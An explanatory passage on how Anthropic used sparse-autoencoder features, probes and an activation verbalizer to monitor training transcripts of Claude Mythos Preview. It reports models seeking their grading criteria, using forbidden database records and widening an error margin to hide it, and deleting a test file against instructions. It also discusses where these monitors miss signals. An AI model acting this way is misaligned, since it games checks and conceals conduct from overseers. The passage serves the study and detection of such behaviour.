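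Anthropic made this kind of search a routine check on the training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), an automated system wrote contrasting pairs of examples to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. The researchers then flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

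Sorting is necessary because a top-1% threshold produces many flags. If 50 features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts independently, together they flag

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

of them. Real features overlap, so the share would be lower, but still far too high for people to read everything.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade it while a feature for strategic manipulation was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt was active. The missing tool was a bug in the training task, which the researchers found through the guilt feature.

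Anthropic also used features to study concealment. An early version of the model had been told not to read certain database records, but one of its searches exposed the answer to its task in them. It used the answer and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active when it chose the margin. The model's written reasoning also revealed the concealment, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the features alone.

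This kind of monitoring doesn't fit neatly into the division between known and unknown concepts. Anthropic named most of the concepts in advance and used synthetic labels to choose the features, but the behavior it found was unexpected. A dense probe trained on the same contrasting pairs could have flagged transcripts the same way. Anthropic doesn't report comparing the two methods for Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, so it's unclear whether the SAE found anything that probes needing less compute would have missed.

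Anthropic built a probe from contrasting prompts to detect whether Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic compared the probe with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, rather than with SAE features. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

The verbalizer also found signs that Mythos Preview was thinking about grading, which the SAE missed. In one training task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, although the model never wrote about it. Features for breaking rules were active, but the researchers found none for awareness of a grader, and without the verbalizer they would have had no reason to think one was missing. They suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned such a feature.
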